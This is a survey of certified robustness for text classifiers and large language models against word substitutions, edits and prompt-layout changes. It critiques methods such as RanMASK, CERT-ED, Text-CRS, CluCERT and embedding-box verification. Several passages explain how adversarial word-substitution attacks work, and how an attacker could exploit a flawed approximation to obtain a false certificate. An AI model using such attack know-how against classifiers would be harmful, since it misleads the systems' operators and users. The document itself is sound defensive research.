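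Several things changed at once between the 74.2% and 87.35% results, so the rise may not be due only to progress in certification. Ye and colleagues also ran the method of Jia and colleagues on their own synonym table and test sample, which lets us follow the rise in steps.

| Method and classifier | Table and test sample | Certified accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, convolutional network | Their own, 1,000 reviews | 74.2% |
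| The same method, run by Ye and colleagues | Similarity of at least 0.8, 1,250 reviews | 79.74% |
| Ye and colleagues, convolutional network | As in the row above | 81.16% |
| Ye and colleagues, BERT | As in the row above | 87.35% |

More than five of the thirteen points came before the certification method changed. The new table may account for much of that gain or very little, since the test sample and the training run also differed. Changing the method added about a point and a half, and changing the classifier added about six. On the much harder task of sorting Amazon reviews into five classes, the smoothing method reached 24.92% and the method of Jia and colleagues reached 14.00%.

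*SAFER* also uses the term "perturbation set" differently, to mean the words from which the method draws its random replacements (up to 100 for each word) rather than the synonyms that the attacker may use. Ye and colleagues find these words by following chains of synonyms, and their example turns "An old story for young girls" into "An aged tale for boyish ladies". A strange sample like this may make the vote less accurate, but the certificate still applies only to the texts that the synonym table allows.

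Later work has changed the methods and models more than the synonym tables. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticizes earlier smoothing methods for giving every synonym of a word the same chance of replacing it, and makes the chance depend on how similar the two words are. *CluCERT* extends certification to large language models. It draws its samples using WordNet, a database of word relations, but its guarantee is not limited to synonyms.

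In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) bound how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes. They criticise interval methods as too conservative, and say that most certified defences unrealistically assume access to the attacker's list of synonyms. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) repeat both criticisms and add a bound on how fast that rate of change can vary. Yet both papers define robustness over a table of nearest neighbours, and the 2026 paper again uses eight per word. An attacker can ignore any table, so the second criticism also applies to their own guarantees.

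In *S-GBT*, Bouri and colleagues report a main result of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but this figure measures accuracy under one particular attack. They took 1,000 texts that the classifier already labelled correctly and counted how many it still labelled correctly after the attack, which takes its substitutes from another database, HowNet, and not from the eight-neighbour table. The 90.7% cannot be certified accuracy, because that cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and this classifier labels only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. The paper proves a theorem about how far the output can move, but it does not report how many texts the theorem certifies. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud claim on IMDB appears in the later paper's results as accuracy under the same attack.

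### What the proof settles and what "synonym" suggests

The word "synonym" suggests more than a certificate over a table proves. Jia and colleagues write about similar words. Ye and colleagues write about synonyms and say they expect every text in the set to mean the same to human readers, though their proof holds even if some texts do not.

Sameness of meaning is also transitive, unlike the relation between neighbouring words in these tables. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as one word, which would have made the classifier robust automatically. When they followed the chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each substitution may be plausible, but enough of them in a row turn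 praise into condemnation. This does not make any certificate false, because certificates allow only one substitution per position, but it does show that the table records words that are close in meaning, not words that mean the same.

Even one link can be doubtful. When Huang and colleagues tried every variant, they found that changing "fails loudly" to "fails aloud" turned a negative prediction positive. The classifier was wrong about the film, but "aloud" is hardly a synonym of "loudly" in that sentence. *CluCERT* gives the example of an airline whose response to delayed flights was "thoughtful", and treats "polite" as a near-synonym, though a passenger might well think a polite response worse than a thoughtful one.

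Small differences can also add up. Jia and colleagues use a language model to filter substitutes, testing each one with the rest of the passage unchanged. But the certificate covers all combinations of substitutes, and these are not filtered. In one of their examples, the search for damaging variants changed 15 words of a review, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

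The table is also incomplete, though the word "synonym" may suggest otherwise. Outside the large group, 79% of the words in the vocabulary have no neighbours, so the perturbation set contains no replacements for them. The 2019 certificates do not cover insertions, deletions or rearranged sentences either. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with words outside the list to future work.

The researchers gave different kinds of reason for the choices behind these sets and proofs. They made some for computational convenience:

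- Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the original text, partly because running the language model again after every change is inefficient.
- They also replaced Alzantot's language model with a faster one, which let them check more of the surrounding text.
- Huang and colleagues verify a region larger than the perturbation set.

They defended others as facts about language, or relied on such facts:

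- Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues use counter-fitted embeddings on the ground that these keep antonyms apart.
- Jia and colleagues use the language model to remove nonsensical substitutions, and forbid repeated substitutions because the meaning would drift.
- They also rely on Alzantot's finding that people judged the altered texts to have kept their original label.
- Huang and colleagues filter by part of speech, presumably to keep the sentence grammatical.

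The principle of tolerance covers the choices in the first list, as long as the certifier states them, but not the claims in the second, which could be false. Several numbers, including the eight neighbours and the 0.8 threshold, come with no argument of either kind. They determine which word substitutions a classifier has to withstand, but a user has no reason to treat them as findings about English.

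The table has no substitutes for words outside its vocabulary of 50,000, so the attacker may not change those words, and a classifier could earn certificates by basing its predictions on them. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted all such words before passing the reviews to the classifier. If they had left the words in, the certified accuracy might have been higher and every certificate would still have been true, but a user would have learned little about how the classifier handles rewording, which is what the certificates are for.

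## Case: certificates over any change of a few words or characters

An attacker can use replacements that are not in the defender's synonym table. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, made this their main objection to the work of 2019 and 2020. They argued that all earlier certificates assume the defender knows how the attacker finds synonyms. Published attacks use tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, take replacements from a language model, or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, certifies a text against any change to at most d of its words. The replacement may be a synonym, an antonym, a misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" or an unrelated word.

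### What the objection applies to

The objection is about the usefulness of the set, and the earlier proofs still hold. Jia and colleagues do not mention an attacker in their theorem. The assumption that Zeng and colleagues call unrealistic is made later, when someone concludes from the theorem that attacks will fail. That conclusion requires the premise that the attacker's text will be in S(x), and the evidence about published attacks is a good reason to doubt that premise.

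RanMASK needs a premise of the same kind, since its certificates help only against an attacker who changes at most d words and adds or removes none. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) make this objection to RanMASK in *CERT-ED*, noting that inserting a single word puts a text outside every certificate based on substitution. They certify insertions and deletions as well, but concede that an attacker may make more edits than the certificate allows.

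These objections matter little to a company that has no attacker in mind and only wants its software to treat "film" and "movie" alike.

### How masking produces a guarantee

RanMASK is a form of randomized smoothing. It replaces randomly chosen words of the text with a placeholder, labels the result with a classifier, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent label. If the placeholders cover every word the attacker changed, the masked copy is identical to the one made by masking the same positions in the original text, so it gets the same label. The attack can therefore change the labels only of copies that show at least one changed word.

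Suppose a text has 20 words, of which each copy shows 2. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(20, 2) = 190 possible copies. If the attacker changes two words, C(18, 2) = 153 copies show neither of them, and the other 37 show at least one. The share of copies at risk is

Δ = 1 − C(18, 2)/C(20, 2) = 37/190 = 0.195.

If at least 0.75 of the copies of the original text vote for "positive", the attacker can reduce that share to no less than 0.75 − 0.195 = 0.555. This is still a majority, so the label is safe. With three changed words, Δ rises to 0.284 and the worst case is 0.466. The label may still hold, but the argument no longer proves it because 0.466 is less than half.

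The theorem that Zeng and colleagues prove subtracts βΔ rather than Δ, where β is the share of the copies at risk that voted for the winning label on the original text. This is correct because the label can lose only votes it had. The calculation above is the cautious case in which β is 1. But β depends on which words the attacker will change, which the certifier does not know. Zeng and colleagues estimate β for randomly chosen positions, find that it is very close to the label's overall vote share, and use the vote share instead. In the example, this makes β 0.75. The subtraction then leaves 0.537 for three changed words, which is enough to certify the label, and 0.474 for four, which is not.

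Using the vote share in place of β can produce a false certificate, because an attacker does not choose positions at random. Suppose at least one of three given words appears in 54 of the 190 copies. Suppose also that 143 copies, a share of 0.753, vote "positive", including all 54, as might happen if these three words express the praise. With the vote share in place of β, the method certifies the text against three changes. But an attacker who changes exactly these words could turn all 54 votes, leaving 89 positive votes out of 190, which is less than half (0.468).

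Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) keep the approximation in the journal version, published under the same title, and it could appreciably affect their results. For a news item of 38 words with 4 visible, a certificate against five changes requires more than 94.6% of the vote if β is 1, but only about 90.2% if β is set to the vote share. The principle of tolerance lets a certifier choose how many changes to allow, but it does not justify the approximation, because whether the majority survives those changes is a question of arithmetic.

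Sampling adds another source of error. In the 20-word example, a computer could run all 190 copies and count the votes exactly. A film review of 231 words with 23 visible has more than 10^31 copies, so the certifier has to draw a sample. Zeng and colleagues draw 5,000 copies and calculate a lower limit for the true vote share. If the classifier labels 3,850 copies (77%) "positive", the certifier uses the lower limit, about 76%. They set α at 0.05, so the true share lies below the calculated limit for at most one sample in twenty. This allowance does not cover the error in β, which would remain even if they ran every copy.

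### From substitutions to edits

RanMASK's main result is for AG News, a collection of short news items that a classifier sorts into four topics. Zeng and colleagues report certificates against any change of five words for more than half of the items. They hid 90% of each text to achieve this, and accuracy on unaltered items was 91.1%. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2%, but the median certificate covered only one word. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK with 90% hidden, the median certificate covered four words. The two groups trained their models differently, so the approximation of β need not explain the difference between their results.

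*CERT-ED* replaces masking with deletion. The program drops each word with a fixed probability and closes the gaps. If "The film was good" and "The film was not good" both lose their last words, what is left may be identical, so a vote over shortened copies can cover insertions and deletions too. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The certified number of edits is then

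r = log(1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2) / log(deletion probability), rounded down.

With shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and a deletion probability of 0.9, this gives 5.67, so r is 5. With a deletion probability of 0.5, the same shares give r = 0. Useful certificates therefore require a classifier that can work from a small fraction of the text. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most six edits when the program deletes 90% of the words.

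Huang and colleagues tested the method on five collections. They added spam and unreliable news because attackers may have little reason to target film reviews or news topics. The table gives the setting they selected for each collection.

| Task | Average words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with *CERT-ED* | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
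| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

For spam and unreliable news, the median is the highest value the formula allows at the deletion rate used.

A larger perturbation set does not guarantee better results under attack. On AG News, Huang and colleagues tried Clare, an attack that can insert words as well as replace them. RanMASK kept 77.3% of its classifications correct and *CERT-ED* 67.9%, although only *CERT-ED* covers insertions. They attribute the gap to the attack's time limit. *CERT-ED* runs faster, so the attacker could query it 8,891 times on average, compared with 4,253 for RanMASK. The ordinary model kept 29.5% correct.

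*Text-CRS* represents the same operations (substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion) as changes to the words' embeddings, to their order, or to both, and uses a different kind of random noise for each operation. At the best noise level for each task, certified accuracy averages 90.2%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. The table of these results gives the noise level but not how large a change the certificates cover. Separate graphs show that certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows.

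The sets are also smaller than the word "deletion" suggests. *Text-CRS* treats a deletion as replacing a word with a blank and moving the blank to the end, and it limits the total number of places that the words and the blank move. Take a 20-word text that fills the program's fixed length. Deleting the first word moves the other 19 words one place each and the blank 19 places, a total of 38. Even with a unanimous vote, the method can certify a total of at most 20. Deleting the last word moves nothing, so it may be covered. Huang and colleagues conclude from this calculation that the guaranteed edit distance is zero for any text of more than two words that fills the fixed length. The certificates may still be true of the sets that *Text-CRS* defines, but those sets do not include every way of deleting one word.

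Later work has made certificates over edits larger or exact. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues vary the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts can lose more words and still be recognisable. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) do without voting and prove a limit on how far one inserted, deleted or replaced character can move a network's scores. If the winning label leads by 2.5 points and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits are safe. These certificates are exact and need only one run of the network. But the method handles only convolutional networks, and on AG News it certifies 38.8% of items for one character edit and 13.9% for two.

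Interval bound propagation worked for synonym tables but is little help here, because its boxes cannot limit the number of changes. If any character may replace any other, the boxes together contain every text of that length, including texts with every possible label.

### "Good" and "bad" in one set

A certificate that covers all one-word changes to a text also covers changing "love" to "hate". Suppose a classifier correctly labels "I love this film" positive and has such a certificate for that text. If the certificate is true, the classifier also labels "I hate this film" positive, so the proof of robustness on the first text also proves an error on the second. Certified accuracy counts the first text as a success and registers the error only if the second text is also in the test set.

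The conflict can arise at any distance. If two texts with different correct labels differ in D words, and the classifier gets both right, their certified radii must add up to less than D. Otherwise some text between them would belong to both perturbation sets, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which certifies inputs that combine text with a second kind of data, uses the fact that the calculation has no term for meaning. For the usual ways of randomly altering text, the worst case depends on how many words or word pieces change, not on what they change to, so the certifier can compute it from one standard altered text instead of searching through all of them. Masking also limits the influence of any single word. In the 20-word example, 171 of the 190 copies hide any given word,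 so changing "love" to "hate" moves the vote by at most a tenth.

Whether this insensitivity is a fault depends on the text and the task. A long review that praises a film in every paragraph is still favourable if someone changes one "good" to "bad", and an advertisement for watches is still spam after almost any change of six words. In such cases the texts in S(x) differ in meaning from x but deserve the same label. But in a one-line review, a single adjective may decide the label.

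On spam, *CERT-ED* certifies six edits and loses 0.2 points of accuracy, while on film reviews of about the same length it certifies two and loses five points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review may depend on whether it contains a word such as "not". Zeng and colleagues found the same problem in an extreme form on single sentences from film reviews. With 30% of the words hidden, accuracy was 92.4%. Hiding 70% gave the median sentence a certificate for two changes but lowered accuracy to 83.3%, and hiding 90% lowered it to 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels. They explain that if "love" is the only positive word in a sentence and most copies hide it, most of the votes come from copies with no sign of the sentiment.

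These losses measure only one drawback, how often the voting classifier is wrong on the original test texts. They leave out how often a correctly classified, certified text has a near neighbour that deserves another label. Readers would have to label the neighbours to measure that.

### What follows from one set to another

Zeng and colleagues restrict their claim in the journal version. A changed text counts as an attack only if it also meets a condition meant to ensure that it deserves the same label as the original, and they write that, strictly, people should judge whether its meaning has changed. The proof in the 2021 version shows, without using such a condition, that the label is constant over every change of up to d words if β is handled correctly. The restricted claim follows because the changes that meet the condition are a subset of these.

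The wide set has a considerable advantage when the texts that matter are hard to specify. The set M(x) of texts that competent readers take to say the same as x has no agreed definition, and nobody could list its members. A certificate for every change of up to d words still covers all the members of M(x) within that distance, whereas a synonym table covers only those its compiler thought of. But the proof covers the harmless changes only by covering all the others too, so the certifier cannot have the guarantee about "decent" without the one about "bad". The claim restricted to M(x) is true whenever the wider one is, but it leaves out the unwanted guarantees.

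The subset rule also relates some of the published sets. If two texts differ in d positions, at most d edits turn one into the other. A *CERT-ED* certificate for r edits therefore implies a RanMASK certificate for r changed words for the same classifier. A single-character edit affects at most two words, as when deleting a space turns "a way" into "away", so a certificate for two word edits covers every single-character edit.

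Sometimes neither set contains the other. RanMASK with a budget of two covers the change from "good" to "dull", which Jia and colleagues exclude, but not a review with three synonyms replaced, which they include. A set limited to synonyms can also be the larger one. For film reviews, Huang and colleagues put the median number of texts in a *CERT-ED* certificate at about 10^14, whereas Jia and colleagues' median synonym set had 10^31. In a long enough text, a few choices at every position give more combinations than all the possible choices at two positions.

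A user who has both kinds of certificate for one classifier can combine them. Both perturbation sets contain the original text, so the classifier gives the same label to every text in either set. If the certificates are probabilistic, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate risks. The published results can't be combined this way because they concern different classifiers. Jia and colleagues certify a network, whereas RanMASK and *CERT-ED* certify votes over copies of the text, which each method alters differently.

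Advocates of synonym tables and of edit distance can agree on which certificates imply which, just as advocates of Carnap's two languages can agree on what is provable in each. But extending Language I to Language II makes more sentences provable, while extending a perturbation set can only reduce the number of texts that pass. The user still has to decide whether certifying film reviews against two arbitrary edits is worth losing five points of accuracy.

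## Case: sets defined by embeddings or chosen by software

With a synonym table or a limit on edits, a user can compare two texts and tell whether a certificate for one covers the other. With some newer sets, the user needs a program to determine which texts belong. In one approach, researchers embed whole sentences and draw regions around the resulting points. In another, they use a language model to pick out the words that matter in a text, and the certificate concerns only those words.

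### Regions around embedded sentences

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024; published in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025) takes the first approach. One of its examples is a chatbot that must by law say it is not human when a user asks. The chatbot needs a classifier that recognises the question in forms as different as "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?". These share only the word "a", so neither a synonym table nor a limit of a few edits would connect them.

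The researchers used a collection of 6,800 questions put to a chatbot. In 2,720 cases the chatbot should disclose what it is, and in another 680 it is unclear whether it should. They merged these two groups as a precaution. Their second collection contains 2,917 queries, about half of them medical, for a classifier that helps a chatbot avoid giving medical advice.

In each classifier, Sentence-BERT, an existing embedding program, turns a whole sentence into a point, and a small network with 30 inputs labels the point. The proofs concern only the small network.

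The simplest region is an ε-cube, which contains every point whose coordinates each differ from those of the embedded sentence by at most ε. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and places "Are you a robot?" at (0.50, 0.20). If ε is 0.05, the region is a square with first coordinates from 0.45 to 0.55 and second coordinates from 0.15 to 0.25. Suppose the network adds the coordinates and labels the input a question about identity when the sum exceeds 0.5. The lowest sum in the square is 0.60, so every point in it gets that label. This proof covers the misspelling "Are you a robt?" if it lies at (0.53, 0.22), but not "Am I speaking with a person?" if that lies at (0.61, 0.18), because that point is outside the square, even though the network labels it correctly.

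Jia and colleagues also used boxes, but only to prove something about texts they had already listed, whereas an ε-cube is defined without such a list.

Casadio and colleagues compared such cubes with boxes built from sentences. A program makes several variants of a sentence, for example by misspelling a word or changing the word order. For some of the medical boxes, the variants come from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. The researchers embed the original and its variants, rotate the coordinates so that the box fits more closely, and take the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.

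### How much language a region contains

An embedding maps each sentence to a point in a vector space, but most points in that space don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an embedding may place sentences with different meanings close together.

They measure the first problem with two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier proves that the label is constant. Generalisability is the share of a large collection of machine-made variants whose points fall inside at least one region. The table gives both for an ordinarily trained network. The verifier ERAN calculates conservative bounds and may fail to prove a true claim, whereas the verifier Marabou is complete, so it can prove or disprove any such claim given enough time.

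| Collection and regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, one large box | 0% | – | 50.91% |
| Robot questions, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, boxes around word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical, one large box | 0% | – | 37.13% |
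| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical, boxes around Polyjuice variants | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences. They contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants of the medical queries. In 30 dimensions, dividing ε by ten divides a cube's volume by 10^30. Casadio and colleagues call the result of judging these cubes by verifiability alone "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

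For robot questions, the boxes built from sentences have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more of the variants, and Marabou verifies more of the boxes than of the cubes. So the shape of a region matters as well as its size.

However, the 47.67% includes variants that fall inside any box, whether or not a verifier has proved anything about that box, and Marabou verified only 11.69% of the boxes. The share of variants inside a verified box could be far lower, and it can't be calculated from these two percentages. Casadio and colleagues report that they could raise verifiability by training the network on the worst points inside such boxes. The same kinds of program made both the boxes and the test variants, so the percentage indicates how well the boxes cover machine-made variants. People who want to know if they are talking to a machine may phrase the question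 quite differently.

A failed verification is also hard to interpret because the misclassified point may not correspond to any text, as with the boxes of Jia and colleagues.

### Points, sentences and Carnap's calculus

Carnap distinguished a calculus from an interpreted language. A calculus consists of symbols and rules for forming and transforming strings of them, and someone can carry out proofs in it without knowing what the symbols stand for. Rules of interpretation give the symbols meaning. He applied this distinction to geometry. A surveyor can't use a theorem of pure geometry about triangles to learn about a field until someone specifies what counts as a straight line there, such as the path of a light ray.

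The theorem about a cube is similar. It states that a function of 30 numbers has the same highest output throughout a region, and it does not mention sentences. The comparison is inexact because the theorem already has a meaning as a statement about numbers, but a user needs a further rule to conclude anything about text from it.

The embedding program supplies part of that rule. Write E(x') for the point that belongs to the text x', and R for the verified region around E(x). We can then define a perturbation set:

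S(x) = all texts x' for which E(x') lies in R.

The classifier gives every text in S(x) the same label, so this is a certificate of the usual form. Anyone with the embedding program can check whether a given sentence belongs to S(x). But nobody can work backwards from the region to a list of its sentences, and x might be the only sensible sentence in S(x).

Users also want the sentences in S(x) to express the same question as x. Whether they do is a factual matter about the embedding, so no definition can ensure it. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding places this sentence inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as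 such a question. The researchers call this an embedding error. They had a related problem with the single large box around all the positive sentences, which also contained known sentences of the other class until they shrank it.

So Carnap's contrast identifies a real gap, but convention only partly fills it. We can choose the rule that assigns points to sentences, but whether neighbouring points belong to sentences with similar meanings is not a matter of choice.

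Such a set can still satisfy Carnap's requirement that people state their rules clearly. His rules for Language II are explicit, although nobody could list everything that follows from them. A certifier who publishes ε, the embedding program and the original sentence has likewise given a rule that others can apply. The description of the machine-made variants is less clear. The preprint of *NLP Verification* explains that negation is unsuitable for medical queries, since "no pain when straightening knee" may need a different label from "pain when straightening knee". However, a footnote lists negation among the changes used for the medical test set.

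The certifier chooses ε, but Sentence-BERT's training determined which sentences lie within that distance, and its developers had other uses in mind. Casadio and colleagues chose the value 0.005 as an extreme case for comparison, small enough to make verification succeed, and not because of anything about meaning.

### A certificate for a shortened text

Methods that have to analyse the inside of a network are hard to apply to large language models, which are very large and often available only through a paid service. *CluCERT* instead uses randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. It proceeds as follows:

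1. A language model rates how important each word of the text is, in response to several differently worded prompts. The program combines the ratings and keeps the L most important words.
2. The program makes altered copies of this shortened text. In each copy it keeps some randomly chosen words and replaces the others with similar ones, which it finds with WordNet, with embeddings and in specialised word lists.
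3. It embeds the copies, sorts them into clusters and discards all but the largest cluster, on the assumption that copies with a distorted meaning will end up in the smaller ones.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the most frequent label wins.
5. From the vote, the program calculates a radius t.

The certificate is meant to cover every text of L words that differs from the shortened text in at most t positions, with a 5% risk of error. The new words can be anything, since WordNet and the embeddings affect only the copies used in the vote.

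This set is centred on the shortened text rather than the original, which matters when an attacker edits the original. Suppose a guest writes "The staff were friendly and the room was very clean", and the program shortens this to "staff friendly room clean". An attacker changes "very" to "never". The language model may then select "never" instead of "staff", which gives "friendly room never clean". This single edit changes three of the four positions in the shortened text, so a certificate with a radius of two would not apply. The certificate would still apply if an attacker changed any number of discarded words, as long as the program kept the same four.

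The proof also has problems. Like the proof for RanMASK, it assumes that two texts produce the same copy if they differ only in words that the copy hides. But *CluCERT* replaces hidden words with synonyms instead of placeholders, and it needs the original word to look up synonyms in WordNet. It might replace "good" with "decent", but if an attacker changes "good" to "awful", it might insert "terrible". The two copies then differ, and the argument no longer limits how far the vote can move.

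The clustering step causes a second difficulty, because the theorem limits the change in the vote over all copies, while the program counts only those in the largest cluster. An attacker's edit could make a different cluster the largest, and the theorem does not limit that effect. *CluCERT* proves that the calculated radius grows if clustering increases the winner's share and reduces the others', but not that the larger radius is correct. The program also estimates one term in its bound from the vote share, much as RanMASK does, so it has the same risk of false certificates described in the previous section. The published argument therefore does not establish the guarantee for the procedure that produced the results.

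Those results are average radii over 2,000 texts from each collection, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that has a language model fill in the hidden words. All the methods used the same shortened texts.

| Method | Film review sentences | News items | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
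| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering accounts for only 0.07 to 0.13 of a word. *CluCERT* also reports attacks on a second model, Vicuna, using a program called TextBugger. With *CluCERT*'s method, 29.8% of the attacks on news items succeeded, compared with 47.1% for RanMASK.

The maths problems are an odd choice for this kind of certificate. Replacing "three" with "four" usually changes the correct answer, so almost every number in them raises the same difficulty as "love" and "hate".

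*CluCERT* meets Carnap's requirement less well than an ε-cube does. The paper includes the prompts, but it does not explain how the program combines the ratings, and the main text gives no value for L. Even with a full description, the set would still depend on a language model that may rate the same words differently later. A simple remedy is to print the shortened text on each certificate, so that a user could count changed words as with any other limit on substitutions.

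The people who built the system decided to measure distance in changed words and to let a model pick the words. For each text, the model's output determines which words matter, such as "staff" but not "very", and the user may never see that output. Letting the model choose is still a practical decision, and someone can give good or bad reasons for it, but they must be reasons for trusting the model's ratings in general.

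### A guarantee about most rewordings

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026), the software chooses individual rewordings at random, and the guarantee allows some of them to fail. The paper studies accidental differences between prompts. Some of the changes affect only the layout, so that "Option 1:" becomes "Option i)", while others insert invisible characters, markup or typing errors. On one set of science questions, layout changes lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the possible answers, by 55 percentage points.

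Let D be the random process that produces a changed prompt x', and let y be the correct label. The certificate for a single prompt has the form

the probability that f(x') = y, when D produces x', is at least 0.9.

To decide whether to certify a prompt, the certifier compares the model's margin on the original prompt, which is how far the model is from changing its answer, with the shifts that random changes cause. Suppose the margin is 2.0, and the changes reduce it by 0.5 on average with a variance of 0.2. The answer becomes wrong only if a change reduces the margin by at least 2.0, which is 1.5 more than the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, the probability of this is at most 0.2/1.5² = 0.089. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so the prompt gets a certificate. If the average reduction were 1.0, the bound would be 0.2/1.0² =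 0.2, and the prompt would not get one.

Zhou and colleagues therefore try to remove the average shift by adding a correction to the model's output. For layout changes, the correction raised the share of certified prompts from 9.4% to 55.7% on Qwen-3-8B and from 7.9% to 17.4% on Llama. In tests, accuracy on changed versions of certified prompts was close to 100%, well above the promised 90%. The certificates rely on an estimate of the range of possible shifts, which the researchers infer from half of the changed prompts, keeping the other half for testing.

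Another guarantee covers new prompts of the same kind. If 56 out of 70 sample prompts receive certificates, the formula gives a probability of at least 57% that the model answers a new, randomly changed prompt correctly. Even if all 70 receive one, this lower limit is only 75%. The limit has a 5% risk of being wrong because of the choice of sample prompts.

The 90% refers to the changed prompts, unlike the 99.9% attached to some certificates based on randomized smoothing. The claim can be true even if one changed prompt in ten gets a wrong answer, and an attacker who can find those prompts can use them every time.

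Unlike a certificate for every member of a set, a guarantee about a distribution can be true even if the model fails on some of the inputs the distribution covers. This matters even without an attacker. Suppose D picks one of ten layouts with equal probability, and the model fails only on the layout that labels the options with Roman numerals. The 90% guarantee is true, but a company whose template always uses Roman numerals will get a wrong answer every time. The certifier therefore has to choose which changes to allow and how often each occurs.

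Zhou and colleagues call their changes semantically neutral. This is plausible for invisible characters, at least for someone reading the prompt on a screen. But one of their tasks is to count how often a word occurs in a sentence, and a typing error in that word can change the correct count. Some of the apparent failures on that task may therefore be correct answers to the altered question.

The paper names the kinds of change and shows examples, which would be most of what is needed to define a set. A probability also depends on how often each kind of change occurs, and the description of the experiments does not give the rates for typing errors, markup and invisible characters. Without them, another researcher could reproduce the types of prompt but not the distribution to which the 90% applies. The researchers chose that distribution when they wrote the program that makes the changes.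 A user whose prompts vary in other ways would have to collect a sample of them and recalculate the certificates.

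## Case: human readers judge machine-made word substitutions

Whether a substitution changes what a text says, or the label it deserves, depends on how people read it. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to read more than 3,000 short texts, some original and some altered by programs that attack classifiers by replacing words. They studied attacks rather than certified sets, but one of the attacks comes from the paper in which Jia and colleagues published their certificates, and others find replacement words by methods that certifiers also use.

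### The texts and the questions

The researchers took nine attacks from the TextAttack software library. BERTAttack, BAE and CLARE get their replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a word from the words around it. FGA, IGA and PSO use evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising altered texts and alters them further. Kuleshov, PWWS and TextFooler search greedily, taking the best substitution they can find at each step. FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster version of Alzantot's attack.

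The attacks targeted classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. The attacks produced 25,283 texts that changed a classifier's label, and the researchers drew the study's altered texts from these. No text had more than 50 words.

The participants included 136 native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 people with professional proficiency and 59 with limited proficiency. Each participant first saw five original and five altered texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed, and had to pick out that many. Finally, they compared these four texts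 with the originals and rated how well each kept the original meaning, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost") to 4 ("yes").

### What the readers answered

Participants chose the label recorded in the dataset for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the other 28.14% of the altered texts. This overstates the effect, because participants also disagreed with the dataset about 11.22% of the originals. The difference of about 17 points is a better estimate of the substitutions' effect.

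| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
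| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

For the first four attacks, the share of original labels did not differ significantly from the share for unaltered texts. It did for the other five, and participants did little better than chance on texts from BAE and CLARE.

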